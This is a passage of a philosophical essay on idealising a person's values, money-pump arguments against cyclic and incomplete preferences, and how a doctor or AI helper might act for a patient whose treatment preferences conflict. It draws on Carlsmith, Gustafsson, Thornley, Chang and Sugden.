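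A more general reply is that values which depend on circumstances are harder to describe but are still facts about the person. An analyst could record what the hunter would want after each kind of education. Even if that record were accurate and complete, the analyst would still need a reason to act on one entry rather than another. It would help to ask the hunter, before any of this education, which changes he would welcome. He might want to learn medicine to save his children, but not want to lose his love of hunting.

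### Carlsmith on choosing how to idealise

If the hunter's answer depends on how we put the question, the analyst also has to decide how the hunter should think about it. Carlsmith argues that there may be no privileged way to do this. He compares people with a robot that has the instruction "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program. We could make the robot cleverer and check that the instruction hadn't changed, but we wouldn't need idealisation to discover the robot's goal, because we could read the instruction. People's beliefs, desires and habits are too entangled for us to read their values in this way. Idealisation is supposed to produce a clear set of values from the tangle, so we can't choose a method by checking whether it preserves values we already know.

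He considers three ways to choose a method. One is to find a method that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Giving the person full information seems the most promising, because then they would have nothing left to learn. But if they are still torn, they will need a way to balance their conflicting intuitions and desires. Requiring them to be calm or empathetic adds a value judgement that doesn't follow from the facts. Someone might think more wisely when calm, but might also need anger to appreciate an injustice.

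The analyst could instead use whichever method the person now prefers. But Clara may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about surgery and family. She might also choose a method and find that it led her to give up something she cherished. She could reasonably take that as a reason to reject the method, so her present preference about methods shouldn't automatically overrule everything else she cares about.

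The remaining option is to use the method that an idealised Clara would choose. But to find out what she would choose, we would already need a method of idealising her. We could require that the idealised Clara a method produces approve of that method, but many bad methods would pass that test. For example, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

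Different methods may still lead to similar conclusions, even if they don't agree about everything. Carlsmith expects nearly all of his plausible idealised selves to reject a life devoted to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call such a life a mistake without knowing which of those selves is the right one. Such partial agreement may be enough for many practical decisions, and it is a good reason not to abandon extrapolation just because its results are sometimes unclear.

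Where idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks we should treat them as advisers, and that the present person must decide how far to trust each one. He thinks the person would still have to make this choice if the selves agreed. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and the process that produced it, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith thinks that people who make such choices are partly creating their values instead of discovering them.

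This argument has little force against simple corrections. Fred could ignore an adviser who told him the diamond was in box B, but then he wouldn't get what he wanted. The argument is much stronger when the advice would change what a person wants for its own sake. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully explained how such a choice could be neither a discovery nor arbitrary. People also have different amounts to lose by deferring. Someone with a commitment she considers worth fighting for has more reason to be wary of a process that might remove it than someone with few settled convictions, who may be glad to follow wherever reflection leads.

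An analyst who accepted Carlsmith's argument would tell Clara what her informed selves advised, instead of giving her a single answer. The analyst would also tell her which experiences and arguments had led to that advice, and whether encountering them in a different order had changed it. Clara could then decide how much weight to give the surgeon and the mother, neither of whom regretted her choice.

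## Acting for a person who has no single ordering

Clara can hear what her informed selves advise and then decide for herself, but someone acting on another person's behalf may have to act before that person has settled what they want. If the evidence gives no single ordering, the helper could press the person to adopt one or look for a way to act without one. Pressing would make sense if lacking an ordering harmed the person or made them irrational. The best-known argument that lacking one is harmful or irrational concerns people with circular preferences.

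### Paying sixty dollars to stay in the same place

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the argument with a story set in 1955. A dean offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), which has less prestige for only slightly more money. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the difference in prestige. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

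If she knows about all the offers in advance, she can escape. She will see that taking B would lead her to pay for A, so she will stop at C. Gustafsson therefore has a version in which the exploiter asks for money first. Suppose the dean offers to leave her alone with A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
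- Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and she prefers B.
- Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and she prefers A even at a cost of $20.

So she pays, although she would have had A for free if she had refused every offer. In a longer version, she pays more than a million dollars.

Few people meet a dean like this, but Gustafsson replies that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person to act irrationally in some possible one. A helper can take the argument seriously without accepting this principle, because switching between options can take time or harm a person's health even when nobody is trying to exploit them. But Andreou (2023), in *Disorderly Preferences*, defends cyclic preferences and interprets the money pump differently.

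### Remembering what one has refused

The money-pump argument is much less convincing against someone whose preferences merely have gaps. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people in 1997. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg and has no preference between it and her long-lost wedding album, even if she gains or loses a dollar in the exchange. She might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

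She does not have to make both swaps. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a similar rule also works when outcomes are uncertain. He adds that following it need not gradually close all the gaps in a person's preferences.

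Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because they make past options matter. When the woman chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer keep the egg for free. He argues that this loss is a sunk cost, and that it can't be irrational to take either of the two things she can still have, since she has no preference between them.

If he is right, an exploiter can do better than hope she makes both swaps. He makes four offers in turn, and she keeps the egg for free if she refuses them all:

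1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and hear no more offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Suppose she avoids any choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. She therefore accepts the third, because refusing could leave her with the album minus a dollar and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for her own egg. Thornley's rule would have protected her, because under it she wouldn't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it.

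The disagreement is about whether having refused an option can matter once it is no longer available. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the arguments rely on people ignoring their earlier choices. Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs also seems too strong. Honouring a sunk cost is a mistake when it leads someone to choose what they now think is worse, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, but Thornley's rule only decides between options that the person doesn't rank. The academic with the three contracts is harder to defend in this way, because refusing C at the end would mean taking something she likes less.

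Gaps in a person's preferences are easier to defend than cycles. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Anyone who meets this condition could fill their gaps to get a complete ordering, though there may be many ways to do it.

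That matters to a helper even if Gustafsson is right. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) considers the suggestion that a rational person with vague desires should pick one ranking and stick to it, to avoid exploitation. Their choices would then be consistent, but the ranking would be arbitrary. An outsider couldn't work out in advance which ranking they would pick, and imposing one on the actual person would treat their interests as more precise than they are.

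### Neither better, worse nor equally good

Before acting on a gap, the helper should check that it isn't indifference. The *small-improvement test* does this by making one option slightly better, like adding a penny to the worker's apple. If A and B are equally good and A⁺ is better than A, then

A⁺ ≻ B.

Adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg may not make the woman prefer it to her album. If it doesn't, she wasn't indifferent.

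Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable. In her best-known example, Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. They aren't equally creative either, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could run from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*.

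The weak point is the claim about small improvements, which resembles the argument that removing one grain can never stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Other philosophers describe such cases differently. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses someone comparing careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, and gives two standard interpretations: either the person's preferences have a gap, or it is indeterminate what they prefer.

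The test doesn't distinguish between these accounts, and someone who knows too little about the two careers would give the same answers. A helper can rule out ignorance by supplying information and repeating the test. The helper can also gauge how close the careers are by increasing the improvement until the person chooses. If an extra $500 a year is enough to make them choose law, the careers were close, and a wrong guess would do little harm. If $50,000 isn't enough, tossing a coin would be a careless way to choose for them.

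### A patient with three answers

Irene, an imagined retired singing teacher, has cancer of the larynx. Removing her larynx would give her the best chance of a long life, but she would lose her natural voice. Radiotherapy would probably save her voice, but it has a lower chance of curing her and requires seven weeks of daily hospital visits. She could also have comfort care alone, but the tumour would slowly destroy her voice and then kill her.

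Irene wants the operation when her granddaughter visits, radiotherapy after an evening with her old recordings, and comfort care after a bad day at the hospital. She understands the facts, and when her doctor reads the three answers back to her, she doesn't disown any of them. The doctor has about three weeks before delay begins to reduce Irene's chances.

### Acting only where her wishes agree

In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says that an AI working from an extrapolation of a person's values should act only on the coherent parts of that extrapolation. If the extrapolation could have several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them itself.

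Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gives more detailed rules for humanity as a whole, which also make sense for one person. Preventing a narrow range of futures requires less agreement than steering into one. Muddle, spread and distance all weaken the case for doing something faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When muddle and spread become too great, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

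Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky downgraded the rules that tie influence to agreement. He worried that they would make the AI's original design too hard to replace, since even a change to the rules would need a compromise. That worry hardly applies to a doctor, who isn't designing a permanent system.

Irene wants pain relief and honest answers in every mood, so the doctor can provide both right away. Her ranking of any two treatments changes with her mood, so the rule that leaves conflicting options unranked doesn't help the doctor choose between them. Keeping options open favours radiotherapy, because a surgeon may still be able to remove her larynx if it fails, but nobody can put the larynx back after an operation. Giving "don't" more weight than "do this" helps less, because "don't take my voice" and "don't let me die" are both requests to prevent something.

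This caution often leads to inaction. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a formal rule that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standard of every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, so the rule would probably recommend it often, which in Irene's case means comfort care.

Postponing the decision has failed if an option expires while the doctor waits for agreement. If radiotherapy became impossible in the fifth week, Irene would have lost it without anyone deciding that she should. The doctor can guard against this by setting a deadline when postponing the decision.

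### Counting her considerations as votes

The doctor could instead view Irene's moods as members of a small committee. In each mood she gives most weight to one consideration, and she scores the treatments on each consideration from 0 to 10.

| Treatment | Length of life | Voice | Freedom from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Radiotherapy | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Comfort care | 0 | 3 | 10 |

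If each consideration has one vote, the operation beats radiotherapy two to one, on length of life and freedom from treatment. Radiotherapy beats comfort care on length of life and voice. But comfort care beats the operation on voice and freedom from treatment, so the votes form a cycle.

This works like a money pump, although nobody is trying to exploit Irene. Suppose she is on the list for the operation and follows the majority whenever someone mentions an alternative. She will switch to comfort care, then to radiotherapy, and then back to the operation. If each change takes a week to arrange, her tumour will have grown for three weeks by the time she is back on the list.

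In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people choose this way. He asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beat one of the others on two of the three qualities, so always choosing the partner who was better on more qualities produced a cycle. Seventeen students chose in that cycle, and none in the reverse one. If the students had tossed a coin for each pair, there would have been about eight cycles in each direction, so careless answers don't explain the result. Most students did have a consistent ranking, though, including 21 who ranked the partners by intelligence.

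Lecouteux and Mitrouchev applied Arrow's theorem to a person's choices in different contexts, but it applies equally to a person's rankings of options under different considerations. No general method can combine these rankings into one ordering while meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

One of those conditions, that no single voter may decide everything, matters less within one person than it does in a country. Citizens could fairly complain if one voter always got their way, but Irene wrongs nobody if she decides that length of life comes first. The theorem also assumes that the method uses only rankings. Irene can say how much each consideration matters, and a weighted total of her scores always gives an ordering:

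total = w₁ × length of life + w₂ × voice + w₃ × freedom from treatment.

With equal weights, radiotherapy scores highest at 5.3, followed by the operation at 4.7 and comfort care at 4.3. If length of life gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the operation scores highest at 6.8. If freedom from treatment gets the 0.6 instead, comfort care scores highest at 6.6. Each of her moods may correspond to a different set of weights, in which case the formula only reproduces the conflict.

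It can still narrow down what the doctor needs to ask. With the weight on freedom from treatment fixed at 0.2, the operation beats radiotherapy whenever the weight on length of life is above about 0.51. If Irene gives length of life 0.7 on both good days and bad days, the doctor can tell that the operation comes out ahead without knowing the exact weight.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee have reason to settle their differences. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can be left with mushroom when two swaps would have got them pepperoni. Each could agree to give up his veto with a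 certain probability. With the right probabilities, their committee would have a complete ranking, and they would get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before.

This works best over many swaps, when both friends expect the same offers and keep their word. Irene decides about her larynx only once, and a commitment she makes while listening to old recordings can't bind her after she comes home from the hospital. Petersen also disputes the general conclusion, because his rule avoids such losses by planning ahead, without completing the person's preferences.

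Kaivanto (2016) proposes an ensemble method for someone with no overall preference, and finds that it is more likely than not to pick the option with the higher utility in hindsight. But there may not be one answer in hindsight for Irene, because living without a voice could change how much she minds losing it.

A vote or formula is less neutral than it looks, because the helper has to decide what counts as a separate consideration. Suppose the doctor lists speaking and singing separately, so that voice has two votes. Radiotherapy now ties with the operation and beats comfort care by three votes to one, and comfort care beats the operation by the same margin. This removes the cycle and makes radiotherapy look best, although nothing about Irene has changed. If renaming or splitting a concern changes the result, a helper who follows the method is making the choice for her.

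### Protecting her opportunity to choose

Sugden would stop trying to rank the treatments. Under his *opportunity criterion*, as Thoma describes it, a person is better off whenever their set of options gains something and loses nothing. The criterion makes no assumption about what the person prefers, so incoherent preferences don't affect it. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens deciding what rules to live under, each of whom can see that they have a continuing interest in more opportunities.

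Thoma thinks Sugden's criticisms don't justify this step. She distinguishes a person's overall preferences from their *direct desires*, such as Irene's desires to live and to speak. If someone who understands the options balances those desires differently on different occasions, it may be indeterminate which option is better for them, but an option they always choose over another is still better for them. On this view, the doctor can say that radiotherapy at a good hospital is better for Irene than the same radiotherapy at a bad one. Thoma admits that her approach still allows some paternalism, because it lets others overrule a person's mistaken choice of means.

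Her argument does not rule out Sugden's criterion as a way to act when there is no ranking. Applying it to Irene would mean making sure all three treatments are really available, perhaps adding a clinical trial, and letting her change her mind until the last moment. If she wants to decide for herself, this respects her more than a formula would.

But the criterion can't compare two sets unless one contains the other. If the hospital can afford to keep only two treatments, the criterion doesn't determine whether Irene would be better off losing the operation or radiotherapy. Every treatment also closes off some options, and someone still has to choose a treatment. If Irene became too ill to choose, a longer list wouldn't help her.

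Failure would be easy to miss because the list of options might look impressive, so the doctor should check whether Irene could use each one. Radiotherapy isn't a real opportunity if she can't get to the hospital every day for seven weeks. Another warning sign would be if she kept asking for advice and receiving more leaflets.

### Helping her form a preference

If Irene has no settled preference, talking to her may help to create one. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a helper should control this influence instead of pretending to have none. It proposes five constraints for AI systems, which would suit a doctor too:

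- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back, not wish things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the helper shifts their preferences.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making their factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping their options open when it is unclear what they want.

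Irene's doctor could introduce her to someone who speaks with an artificial valve after the operation, and to someone who has been through the radiotherapy. Irene could spend a few days imagining that she had chosen one treatment and then the other. Chang thinks a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason to prefer it. The doctor can give Irene the opportunity to make that commitment but can't make it for her.

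The doctor might produce the preference and then treat it as Irene's own, and some of the constraints offer little protection against this. The quickest way to increase her inner coherence might be to persuade her that singing was never very important. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences she has at the end, so a sufficiently persuasive doctor would pass, as would Carlsmith's brainwashed paperclip lover.

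Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the helper and those they would have under some baseline. The constraint is that

Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B limits the total influence and δ limits sudden shifts. The paper leaves both limits and the baseline for others to choose. It suggests that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, and it accepts that non-intervention is a bad standard for someone with an addiction. For Irene, the choice could decide the result. If the baseline is an ordinary conversation with a surgeon, and surgeons tend to talk patients into operations, then doing the same to Irene would count as no influence at all.

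A hospital could look for hidden influence by assigning similar patients to counsellors at random. If 60% of one counsellor's patients chose the operation and only 30% of another's did, and the groups were too large for chance to explain the gap, the counsellors would be shaping the choice. Irene is only one patient, so her doctor could instead ask a colleague who doesn't know her latest answer to discuss the options with her in a different order. If her new preference stays the same after that conversation, a visit from her granddaughter, an evening with her recordings and another bad day at the hospital, the doctor has good reason to act on it.

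She may still give three different answers at the end of the three weeks. The doctor could then recommend radiotherapy because she could still have the operation afterwards, and should tell her that this is the reason. If the doctor told her that she really wanted radiotherapy, that would be a guess, and she might believe it.
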